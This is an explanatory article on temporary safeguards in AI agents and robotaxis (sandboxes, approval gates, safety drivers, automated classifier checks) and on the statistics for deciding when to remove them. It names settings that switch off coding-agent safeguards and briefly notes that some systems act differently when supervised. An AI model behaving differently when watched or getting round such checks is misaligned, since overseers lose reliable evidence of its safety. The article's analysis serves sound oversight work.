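# Temporary safeguards in AI development and the evidence for removing them

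## What temporary safeguards are and how they end

On 13 March, Motional, a robotaxi company majority-owned by Hyundai, began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in self-driving cars, each with an employee behind the wheel to watch the road. The company already expected to run the service without that employee by the end of the year (Motional, 2026). On 2 December it started selling rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat (Nam, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*, 2026).

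The employee behind the wheel was a temporary safeguard, a protection that a developer uses in testing or early rollout and intends to remove or reduce later. Most protections in a car or a computer are permanent. Carmakers don't plan to remove the brakes once the software has driven enough miles, and a company that restricts who can open its payroll files doesn't expect to lift the restriction after a year without problems. Whether a safeguard is temporary depends more on the developer's plan than on the equipment, though the plan can greatly change the equipment. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with safety drivers aboard. In September 2026, Tesla sent out dozens of Cybercabs that have brakes but no steering wheel or brake pedal for a safety driver to use, as Condon reported in *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026).

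A temporary safeguard prevents harm today, but it also has an awkward second role that a seat belt doesn't have. The results a system builds up while the safeguard is in place usually become the grounds for removing it.

### Sandboxes, approval gates and backup operators

Sandboxes and approval gates are mostly used with AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as running commands, as well as answer questions. Backup operators are most familiar from vehicles.

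A sandbox is a computing environment cut off from real systems, so that an agent's mistakes stay inside it. In the strictest form, the agent works on copies, such as a dummy database and an invented inbox, without internet access. Coding agents often use a looser form on the user's own machine. *Sandbox*, a documentation page for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes limits on which files the agent can change and whether its commands can use the network. These limits also apply to any program the agent launches, which matters because coding agents do much of their work by launching other programs.

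A sandbox applies a fixed rule when an action reaches its boundary, without weighing whether the action is a good idea, so it blocks a harmless download as readily as a theft of data. It does not restrict actions inside the boundary, so an agent with permission to edit a project folder can ruin the project. The main burden of keeping a sandbox is maintenance. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of its coding agent, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

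An approval gate is a point at which a person must agree before the system's action takes effect. In its manual mode, which was the standard setting until August 2026, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Requiring a doctor to sign each prescription renewal that an AI system proposes is also an approval gate. Because the person reviews the action before it happens, the gate can in principle stop any error the person notices, including one that nobody thought to write a rule against. But each approval takes a little attention and time. Anthropic acknowledges that people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve, so heavier use can make the gate less effective.

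A backup operator, called a safety driver or safety monitor in a vehicle, watches a system that acts without asking permission and can take over or stop it. The operator steps in when something looks wrong, so the error is already under way and must unfold slowly enough for a person to see it, understand it and respond. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, the vehicle-safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks the often-quoted ten seconds for a handover may be enough for an alert driver on an empty highway, but a driver called back from another task into a confusing emergency might need 45 seconds or a minute. An operator who has been watching all along should respond faster, but that requires a person in every car whenever it runs.

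Products often combine these protections. Codex, for example, works freely inside its sandbox and stops at an approval gate when it needs to go outside. The residual risk is the risk that remains with all current safeguards in place. Removing the approval gate adds only the risk from errors that the gate alone was stopping. There may be many such errors or almost none, and a count of refused requests does not show how many, since the sandbox might have blocked some of the same actions anyway.

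### Why developers plan to remove them

The most obvious reason to remove human operators from vehicles is labour cost. Motional's passengers pay the same fares as in conventional Uber cars, according to Nam, so a robotaxi with an operator aboard earns the same as a taxi while the company still has to pay the operator. Koopman describes the industry's real contest as reducing human attention enough for the business to be profitable, without causing a catastrophe by managing the reduction badly.

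Delay matters more with software agents because every permission prompt halts the work until someone answers it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let an automated check replace most prompts ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic sells the product, and some of the gap may come from differences in the customers, who chose to adopt the new mode. Still, fewer interruptions very likely made some difference.

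Some products are valuable because they work unattended. Nuro, a developer of self-driving vehicles, uses Claude Code to run research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. If an agent needed approval at 2 a.m., it would sit idle until someone woke up. Requiring a driver in a driverless taxi would similarly undermine its purpose.

These reasons apply whether or not the system is safe without the safeguard, so a company can set a target date well before it has the evidence, as Motional did in March. Developers do sometimes argue for removal on safety grounds. Anthropic argues that its automated check stops more dangerous commands than tired users do, and if that is true, keeping the prompts would be riskier. But supporting that argument requires measuring the performance of both the check and the users, while removing a safeguard saves time and wages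 even if no one takes those measurements.

### Four ways a safeguard ends

The simplest way to end a temporary safeguard is to remove it without replacing it. Coding agents let users do this. Claude Code has a setting called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. In Codex, users can combine `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox, with `never`, which removes the approval prompts. Both developers included a warning in the setting names. Users remove these safeguards one machine at a time, and nobody has to provide evidence for the removal first.

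A developer can instead reduce the safeguard to checks on a sample. A doctor who used to review every renewal might review one in twenty, chosen at random. About 95% of the system's errors would then go through unseen, so the review would prevent few of them, but it would still give an estimate of how often the system errs and a chance of noticing if the rate climbs. A developer can also limit checks to certain types of action. Under one Codex setting, a command needs approval only if it falls outside a trusted set. This is sensible if the trusted commands really are harmless, since any harmful one in the set would run without approval.

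A third possibility is to hand the job to an automated checker. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Before each action runs, a classifier model judges whether it is acceptable, aiming to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approvals. OpenAI's Codex offers a similar option, in which a reviewer agent can handle eligible requests instead of the user. The approval step still comes just before the action, but the checker is itself an AI system that makes errors, so its reliability has to be established separately. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

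Robotaxi companies have mostly moved the human role to a remote site instead. Interiano (2026) told a US senator in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, a driverless-truck company, had retrained some of its former vehicle operators to assist the trucks from its offices. Such a move can greatly change the ratio of people to vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

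Waymo's remote staff also work differently from safety drivers. They do not watch the cars continuously but answer requests from the driving software, which can accept or reject their advice. A safety driver can react to a hazard that the software has missed, but a remote assistant who waits for a request will not learn of it. Koopman attributes many robotaxi incidents to the software's failure to detect that it was time to ask for help. Remote assistance therefore protects against a narrower set of errors than a safety driver does. It is also hard to tell from outside how much the cars depend on it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven autonomous-vehicle companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all of them rely on remote staff and that none would disclose how often those staff step in.

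### Deployment as a series of steps

A safeguard can shrink or change hands before it disappears, so "deployment" rarely happens on a single day. Nuro's robotaxi programme with Uber and the carmaker Lucid shows the usual sequence. Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, traces it from December 2025, when Nuro began testing the cars on public roads with a safety operator in the seat. The company also ran them without a driver on a closed course and in large-scale simulation. California granted a permit for driverless testing in May 2026, and in November the companies announced that testing with an empty driver's seat had begun in four Bay Area cities. Uber employees are to ride next, and the public launch has slipped to early 2027.

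Each step changes some part of the operating conditions, which are the tasks, places, users, permissions and software version for which a developer has gathered evidence. Motional logged more than a million miles of test driving in a pilot that began in 2022 with safety operators in the driver's seat. Dnistran, in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, reports that the driverless service opened with a handful of cars, serving set areas between noon and 10 p.m. Those limits are also safeguards, and they are temporary because Motional plans to add cars, hours and cities.

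Anthropic first made the automated check the default on individual and team plans and kept it optional for large organisations, which gave their administrators time to review it.

Going in steps means that a mistake at an early step reaches fewer people, but it also makes it easy to apply evidence from one step to a later step it doesn't support. To justify a step formally, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument covers only that use. A safety case for a few cars on the Las Vegas Strip in the afternoon does not cover hundreds of cars at three in the morning, even if the software is identical.

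### Hoare's lifejacket

The worry about removing safeguards is older than AI agents. In *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973), the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare objected to a common habit among programmers. They looked for errors using a special compiler (the software that turns code into something a machine can run) that added extra checks, then switched to the standard compiler, which had no such checks, once the program seemed to work. Hoare called this absurd, because the checks ran while nobody relied on the results and disappeared when a wrong result could do serious damage. He compared it to a sailor who wears a lifejacket while practising ashore and "takes it off as soon as he goes to sea".

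Hoare also pointed out that nobody can guarantee that the two compilers will give the same results, especially when the program contains a subtle error. The program might therefore behave differently in service than it did in testing, and the programmer would have no checks left to help find out why.

Some users agreed with Hoare. In his later Turing Award lecture, he recalled asking customers whether they wanted an option to turn off one such check, which caught programs reaching past the end of a list, so that finished programs would run faster. They unanimously said no because they knew how often the error occurred in real use.

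The comparison with AI is limited. Hoare's check used some machine time and worked equally well however often it ran, so keeping it forever was a reasonable thing to ask. A safety driver has to be paid, and a person who has approved two hundred harmless commands may not read the next one. Testing a robotaxi on a public road is also hardly practice on dry land, since the danger is already real. Some safeguards probably should be removed. But Hoare's objection still applies to removing a protection because a stage of development has ended, when nobody has learned whether the system can do without it. For both a safety driver in Las Vegas and a prompt on a programmer's screen, the question is what someone would have to know before removing the safeguard.

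## Why a good record under supervision can mislead

Suppose a coding agent works behind an approval gate for six months and never deletes anything it shouldn't. It may have proposed no dangerous commands, or it may have proposed hundreds that its users refused. The files would look the same either way. A supervised record describes the system and the safeguard working together, so the better the safeguard is, the less anyone can learn from the record about the system alone.

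### The catch rate

Suppose the system makes dangerous errors at a rate r, and the safeguard catches a share c of them (its catch rate) before they do harm. The remaining errors do harm at a rate of r(1 − c), the only rate that appears in the supervised record. Without the safeguard, every error gets through, so the rate of harm rises to r. Removing the safeguard therefore multiplies the rate of harm by 1/(1 − c).

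Two systems might each make 10 dangerous errors per million actions. If the first system's safeguard catches 90% of them, one error per million causes harm, and removing the safeguard would raise that to ten, a tenfold increase. If the second system's safeguard catches only 10%, nine errors per million already cause harm, and removing it would raise that to ten, an increase of about a ninth. A manager comparing the two records would think the first system nine times safer, although both are equally prone to error, and would probably remove its safeguard, which was preventing far more harm than the second system's.

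The error rate r cancels out of the multiplier, so counting harm, for however long, doesn't tell a developer how much harm will increase when the safeguard is removed. The multiplier depends only on the catch rate c, and it is very sensitive to c when the safeguard is good. Removal increases harm fiftyfold if the safeguard catches 98% of errors and a hundredfold if it catches 99%. The problem is much milder with a mediocre safeguard. A developer who could show that c is at most one half would know that removal can at most double the harm.

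The formula uses a single number for c, but a safeguard may catch nearly all errors of one kind and almost none of another. It also keeps r the same after the safeguard is removed, though some systems act differently when supervised. If other safeguards remain, c should include only the errors they would have let through.

Safeguards can also cause harm. A safety driver may grab the wheel just as the software is about to brake correctly, or a user may refuse a command that would have fixed a security hole. If such mistakes cause harm at a rate h, the observed rate is r(1 − c) + h, and removing the safeguard increases harm only when rc is larger than h. In the example with a 10% catch rate, the safeguard prevents one harmful error per million actions. If mistaken interventions cause two, total harm is eleven per million with the safeguard and ten without it. This is probably unusual for attentive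 drivers. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the robotaxi developer Nuro, reconstructed 82 collisions and near-collisions between ordinary road users and found one in which the human reaction made matters worse. Tired or badly informed supervisors could easily do worse.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced the accidents partly to the absence of protections found in the previous model, the Therac-20. That model had mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from operating in an unsafe state, and independent circuits that monitored its electron beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied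 on software instead. Some of that software came from the older machines.

The software contained a timing fault. Both models could treat patients with X-rays or electrons, and the Therac-25 needed about eight seconds to set its magnets for the chosen treatment. If an operator entered one mode and finished changing it within those eight seconds, part of the program missed the change. The machine could then fire with some components set for X-rays and others for electrons. This happened twice at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986, and both patients died.

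The fault was hard to find because it depended on how fast the operator typed. After the second accident, the clinic's physicist worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. He had to practise before he could enter the sequence fast enough to reproduce the error. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until the physicist explained that he had to type quickly. An operator who had entered hundreds of prescriptions would type that quickly naturally.

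Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation centre that used a Therac-20 for teaching, heard about the accidents. Whenever a new class started, his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. Borger tried out the odd ways beginners edited the settings and found that certain sequences went with the blown fuses. The Therac-20 had the same software fault that had killed patients in Texas, but its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance in Chicago.

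The Therac-20's safeguards seem to have caught this fault nearly every time, so its lack of injuries gave almost no information about the software. AECL nonetheless relied on past use in its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25. It assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the calculation. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion.

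The case doesn't exactly match the removal of a safety driver. AECL built a new machine without the interlocks, and Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering and a failure to follow up early complaints. But the blown fuses in Chicago had been a warning for years. Each one was an intervention, a case where a safeguard blocks or corrects the system, and nobody before Borger had worked out what would have happened without the safeguard.

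AECL eventually added a hardware shutdown that worked independently of the software. That independence matters because a safeguard that shares a fault with the system may fail with it. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published about thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Planting dangerous cases and running silently

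Testers can estimate a catch rate most directly by planting cases known to be dangerous and counting how many the safeguard stops. If a tester slips 50 destructive commands into an agent's requests and users refuse 45, the catch rate for those commands is 90%. Ordinary logs record the refusals but don't identify the dangerous commands that users approved without noticing, so testers can't calculate the catch rate from them.

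The result depends on the choice of cases, since a command that plainly wipes a disk is easier to catch than one that quietly changes the wrong customer's record. People also look harder when they suspect a test. Planting real hazards on a public road would be unacceptable. Waymo (2020) describes staging them on closed courses and in simulation instead, with thousands of simulated scenes in which the software must brake or steer immediately to avoid a collision. These tests help estimate how often the software errs in such scenes, but not how many of its errors a safety driver would catch.

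Silent running, also called shadow running, is another way to estimate the system's error rate. The system receives the same information as the person doing the job and records what it would do, but its decisions have no effect. For prescription renewals, the software could record its answer before the doctor decides, and a second doctor could then judge the cases where the two differed. The second opinion is necessary because the first doctor may have been wrong. It also makes sense to check some cases where the software and the first doctor agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

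A renewal decision is largely complete once someone has made it, but driving is harder to test silently because each action changes what happens next. If the silent software would have braked and the human driver didn't, the cameras went on to record a drive that the software would not have had. Rerunning software on old recordings has the same weakness. Waymo values this method because it can cover very long distances cheaply, but it gives more weight to drives in which the software controls the car and simulation covers only the moments after an operator takes over. It wants both kinds of evidence before it removes the operator.

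Roy-Singh and colleagues describe a simulation using recorded traffic in which Nuro's software turned right into a road where traffic had been waiting for a school bus, then stopped unnecessarily after entering the lane. The next car in the recording couldn't react and kept coming. When the researchers replaced it with a model of how human drivers respond, 91.5% of the modelled drivers avoided a collision. The software had still made a bad stop, but the recording alone greatly exaggerated the likely consequences.

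### Simulating what each takeover prevented

Counterfactual simulation takes the interventions that occurred and estimates what would have happened without them. The best-known early example is *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel, and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

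For each takeover, the researchers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data from just before the operator stepped in, and simulated the next few seconds. They used the software version that was running in the car at the time, because later versions had been improved using these incidents. They then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else. If it did, they replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of how a human would brake or swerve. If the simulation still ended in contact, they estimated how severe it would have been.

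The cars had 20 real contacts, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle. Another 27 operator takeovers were followed by contact when the events were simulated without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted two of the real contacts as simulated because they would have been worse without the operator, so the published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

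Excluding the one real collision on the driverless miles, 19 real contacts happened with operators present, and the operators prevented an estimated 27 more, a catch rate of about 59%. On those figures, there would have been roughly 2.4 times as many contacts without the operators. That increase is much smaller than the tenfold rise in the earlier example, but anyone judging the software by its real contacts alone would have thought it more than twice as safe as it was.

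The average also hides a large difference between kinds of collision. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 actually happened, mostly because another driver hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Of the 15 angled collisions, the kind typical of crossing or turning traffic, 14 were simulated. Removing the operators would therefore have led to more collisions overall and many more of the angled kind, which tend to injure people. None of the 47 events was severe enough for Waymo to expect life-threatening injuries, but 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to say much about crashes that rare.

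The simulated half of these results depends on assumptions about how other people behave. Schwall and colleagues describe a case in which the software slows for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps driving, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. Replaying that driver's recorded movement would produce a collision with the slower simulated car, although the driver would probably have slowed too. Modelling the driver's response avoids this error, but the published results used models that always give the same response to the same situation. Real drivers vary, and some are looking away when they need to react. The simulation can therefore produce collisions that a real driver would have avoided and miss others that a distracted driver would have caused.

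The researchers sometimes have to judge another driver's condition. In one event, a car was travelling the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, but Schwall and colleagues assumed the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not swerve, so the simulation ended in a 29 mph collision. That assumption seems reasonable, but it determines the result. Waymo's behaviour models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily rerun the events with different assumptions.

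More recent work shows how much the choice of model matters. In a pilot for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a simulated car braked in front of a standard model of a following driver, and no collisions occurred. The model keeps very large gaps, so the researchers switched to a range of timid and aggressive drivers. A developer that used the standard model to assess takeovers could have concluded that its operators were preventing no collisions. It is also difficult to repeat a scene exactly, even in simulation. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated drives rerun with different manoeuvres, keeps the route, scenario and random seed fixed, but the surrounding traffic and signals can differ between runs.

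Roy-Singh and colleagues tested predictions of this sort against known outcomes. They replaced a single yes-or-no result with probabilities, so a scene in which 56% of modelled drivers avoid a collision counts as 0.44 of a collision. Across 82 reconstructed scenes from a large American study of everyday driving, the method predicted 17.15 collisions, and 17 had occurred. This close match overstates the method's accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The method predicted only 12.6 collisions in the scenes that ended in one, and 4.56 in the scenes that didn't. On a second set of scenes, drawn from dashboard cameras, it predicted 78.7 collisions, but 131 had occurred.

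The researchers attribute much of the second gap to selection, since the dashboard videos contained far more collisions than near misses. A model of the general population will tend to predict fewer collisions in a set of scenes chosen because they ended badly. This explanation is fair, but it means the method needs a representative set of scenes. Even then, the predicted total is more reliable than the prediction for any one event.

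This test also covered ordinary drivers, not takeovers. Nuro considered its own test drives unsuitable because safety drivers react faster than average and interrupt the scenes that researchers most want to see play out. Nobody can directly check a prediction of what would have happened without a takeover, because the takeover prevented it. Developers can check the prediction's components, as Waymo does when it compares simulated braking with real braking on a closed course. They can also compare total collisions with the forecast after the operators are removed. The Phoenix results imply about 7.5 contacts per million miles without operators, or about half a contact over the 65,000 driverless miles. There was one contact, and Waymo had extended the period to include it. With so few miles, that result neither supports the forecast nor counts against it.

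### Why the number of takeovers is a poor measure

Counting how often the operator takes over from the software requires no modelling. The self-driving car industry calls these takeovers disengagements, and for years California required companies testing the cars to report them. But the count includes both dangerous errors that the operator caught and false alarms, when the software was doing fine. It will fall if the software improves, but also if operators grow more relaxed or start to miss real dangers. In that last case, the figures improve while the testing becomes less safe.

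Most takeovers in the Phoenix data had little to do with collisions. More than 99.9% led to no simulated contact, so the 27 that did came from a total of more than 27,000. Waymo counted every switch out of automated driving, and most were for reasons unrelated to safety.

Operators also differ in how cautious they are. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger et al., 2026) reports 30 takeovers during 236 km of tests with a self-driving van near Munich. An expert reviewed the logs and classed six of the takeovers as unnecessary. In five of those six, the van was approaching an object it had already detected, and the safety driver apparently didn't trust it to respond. A more trusting driver might have recorded 24 takeovers with identical software, which would have looked like a 20% improvement.

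In the same test, the link between the computer and the van's controls failed twice while the computer was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. A raw count of takeovers gives each of those failures the same weight as a nervous tap on the brake. Sorting takeovers by severity is much more informative, although Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are subjective, and deciding that the van "would have recovered" means judging what would have happened without the takeover.

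Comparing companies is harder still. Published analyses of the Californian reports, which Seegert and colleagues cite, give rates from two disengagements per 10,000 miles to three per mile. Some of that range must reflect real differences in the software, but critics have long complained that companies interpret the definition of a disengagement differently. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with more precise measures of safety-relevant events. The department announced in April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, that it had adopted its new rules. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the new measures include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

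Events such as hard braking depend less on how nervous the operator is. But a good safety driver can prevent some of them by stepping in early, so a low count from supervised driving still needs to be read alongside an estimate of the catch rate.

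## How much trouble-free operation is enough

Even if a developer avoids the problem of the catch rate, perhaps by testing the system with no safeguard in place, and nothing goes wrong, the record still has to be long enough to be useful evidence. Most people can see that ten clean runs prove little, but few could say how much 250 clean runs prove, or 380,000 miles without a failure. The calculation is short when there are no failures.

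### The rule of three

Let each trial have the same chance p of failing, whether a trial is a prescription renewal, a command or a mile of driving. It then succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next, n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening, and treat anything higher as ruled out:

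(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 250 such trials the bound is 1.2%, so the system could still fail about once in every 84 cases.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies the exact formula to a common rule of thumb for AI agents, that ten clean approvals are enough to stop asking. Ten clean trials leave a failure rate of up to 25.9% possible. A flawless agent could produce that record, but so could one that gets a quarter of its actions wrong. The bound is easy to misread as a forecast that the next action has a one-in-four chance of failing. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put that chance at one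 in twelve after ten clean trials.

The same method works when there have been some failures. The tester finds the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. For small rates, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 9.2 after four and 15.7 after nine.

### Utah's pass marks

Utah is letting the company Legion Health use AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions, with doctors' review shrinking in phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement between the AI and a doctor on the first 250 requests, and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

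The first pass mark allows four disagreements in 250, since five would be exactly 98% agreement. Four in 250 is an observed rate of 1.6%, but it is compatible with a true rate of about 3.6%. The second pass mark allows nine disagreements in 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%. Luck also matters a good deal near the threshold. A system that truly disagrees with doctors 2% of the time would pass the first test on about 44% of attempts, and one that disagrees only 1% of the time would fail it about once in nine attempts.

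Counting disagreements has an advantage over counting harm, because it records the AI's mistake even if the doctor stops it. But it counts a trivial difference of opinion the same as a dangerous renewal, so Legion could pass the second test with nine dangerous renewals. An error that occurs once in 1,000 requests would also have a 29% chance of never appearing in the first 1,250. Utah separately asks for monthly reports of complaints and adverse outcomes, which should help detect errors that cause noticeable harm.

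Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study what assessors lose when records don't distinguish between types of failure. Their example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't show which happened. They found that assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such logs even when they tried to use them cautiously. A pass mark for dangerous disagreements alone would be more informative, though someone would have to decide which disagreements were dangerous.

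### What breaks the rule

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and neither the system nor its operating conditions change.

Cases are least likely to be independent when they resemble one another. Suppose 250 clean renewals came from 25 patients, each with ten nearly identical requests. If each patient's requests always succeed or fail together, the developer has only 25 independent results, and the bound rises from 1.2% to about 11%. A similar problem arises when an agent runs the same command in the same project all week.

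When the system changes, only the cases handled since the change count toward the bound. If the developer updated the software during the test and the current version handled only the last 90 cases, those cases support a bound of 3.3%. The earlier cases are probably still useful evidence, but the rule doesn't include a way to count them at partial weight.

Conditions can change with the weather or with a new group of users. Removing a temporary safeguard also changes them, and that change matters most here. With the safeguard in place, a count of harm bounds only r(1 − c), the rate of errors that get past it, where r is the system's own rate of dangerous errors and c is the share the safeguard catches. If nothing goes wrong in 250 supervised cases and the supervisor catches 90% of dangerous errors, r could still be about 12%. Taneja and Weber concede that their own calculation for agents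 has this flaw. They calculate the failure rate under human review, but the operator needs the rate without review, which Taneja and Weber know of no way to get from the approval log.

### Rare disasters and impossible tests

The trouble-free record required grows quickly as the event gets rarer. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). By the rule of three, that record rules out only incident rates above about one per 127,000 miles.

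*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses figures of about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for American drivers, or one every 526,000 miles. If "notable" meant a reported crash, Tesla's 380,000 clean miles would be compatible with a crash rate anywhere from far below the human average to four times that average. Tesla would need about 1.6 million clean miles to rule out a rate worse than the average. Without a definition of "notable", it is also hard to say which events were absent from the 380,000 miles.

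Deaths are much rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate itself to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need to drive even farther, because they would have fewer deaths to count.

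Engineers had reached this conclusion about aircraft two decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would average about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running ten copies at once could expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure.

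Developers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the falling failure rate, but reaching a very low rate this way can take impractically long, because testing finds the common faults first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first few repairs. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

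The two engineers found one partial exception. If a system makes few decisions and each takes a fraction of a second to test, testers can run through years of work quickly. With one decision a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure falls to about 1.3 years. Prescription renewals are closer to this than driving is, since a company could run thousands of old requests overnight. But someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which the engineers note often takes longer than running the test.

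In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that some requirements are so strict that a system could fall well short of them and still pass any test its developer could practically run. Most of the confidence that a system meets such requirements has to come from what people knew before the test began.

In a message that Jones (2025) quoted in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini still accepts RAND's conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that imperfect cars could improve faster in use and save more lives overall than waiting would, but also that one bad crash could turn the public against them.

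### Letting each safe period justify the next

The 275-million-mile figure applies to the question of whether the cars will be as safe as human drivers indefinitely. A company sending out five cars for six months could ask the easier question of how likely those cars are to have no accident in that time.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) made this argument for aircraft. An airliner type might eventually make tens of millions of flights, but a manufacturer may manage only about a thousand test flights before certification. At certification, the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation, which then provide evidence for a larger fleet.

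In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much confidence in future safety each period of safe operation can justify. Their model starts with the prior probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it has none, it will never cause an accident through such a fault. If it has some, its accident rate is unknown, and the researchers assume the rate that gives the worst forecast.

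After a clean record, a later accident is most likely if faulty systems have a moderate accident rate. A very dangerous system would probably have had an accident already, and a nearly perfect one probably won't have one soon. Suppose we start out 92% confident that a system has no faults, see one year without an accident, and plan to run the same fleet for five more years. Out of 1,000 such systems, 920 have no faults and 80 do. At the worst accident rate, about 55 of the 80 get through the first year without an accident, and only about 9 of those get through the next five. So of the 975 systems that look clean after a year, about 46, or just under 5%, will have an accident later. That leaves slightly more than 95% confidence that the next five years will be free of accidents.

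The result depends on the ratio of future to past operation, so with the same prior belief, one trouble-free month would justify five more. Bishop and colleagues call this limit the confidence horizon. The table gives the prior belief needed for 95% confidence under their model.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior belief needed | Same horizon in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
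|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% | 0.02 times the period so far |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 times |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 times |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 times |
| 10 | 93% | 2.32 times |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 times |

Someone with almost no prior belief can justify very little further operation. After a clean year, a 7% prior belief supports only about two more weeks with the same fleet. To justify a period a hundred times as long as the record, someone needs about as much confidence beforehand as they want afterwards, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

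The last column matters because a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one of the paper's examples, five automated vehicles run for two years without an accident on a restricted site such as a factory or mine. With a 92% prior belief, those 120 vehicle-months justify another 600, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months. This is probably the most useful part of the model for a developer, since it turns the general advice to expand slowly into a schedule.

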